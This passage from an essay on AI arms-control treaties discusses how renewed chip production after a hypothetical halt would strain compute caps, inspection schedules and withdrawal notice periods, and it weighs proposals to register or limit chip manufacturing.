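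None of these initiatives appears to address a shortage of chips. Chips came up around the Shenzhen summit only in a dispute over export controls, which Washington had tightened three days earlier. OpenAI's proposal would gain little from a halt, because it limits what a model can do, not how much compute its developer uses. Its one advantage over a compute cap is that negotiators wouldn't have to keep lowering the limit as training methods improve.

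### When new chips arrive

An agreement made during a halt in chip production would be hardest to sustain as factories reopened. The side that expected new chips first would have reason to delay signing or demand better terms. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* describes this as a general tension between the benefits rivals would share from a deal and each one's wish to get the best terms for itself.

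New chips would also leave less time to react if a state broke the cap. Suppose that during the halt a state would need 12 months to complete a forbidden training run, even using every chip it had. If the halt ended and its stock tripled each year, the same run would take four months after the first year and about 40 days after the second. Inspectors who had been able to visit twice a year would then need to watch continuously.

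The Washington Naval Treaty required two years' notice to leave, which gave other countries time to start building battleships. The same notice period would be much less useful in an AI treaty, since a state that ignored it could finish a prohibited training run within weeks.

Negotiators could prepare by requiring every new factory to register its chips from the start of production. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would go further and limit how many chips factories could make, which would in effect prolong the shortage by treaty. After years without new chips, AI companies and their customers would strongly oppose such limits. A cap on training runs alone would be easier to keep, because most of the new chips could go to hospitals, businesses and other users without violating the cap.
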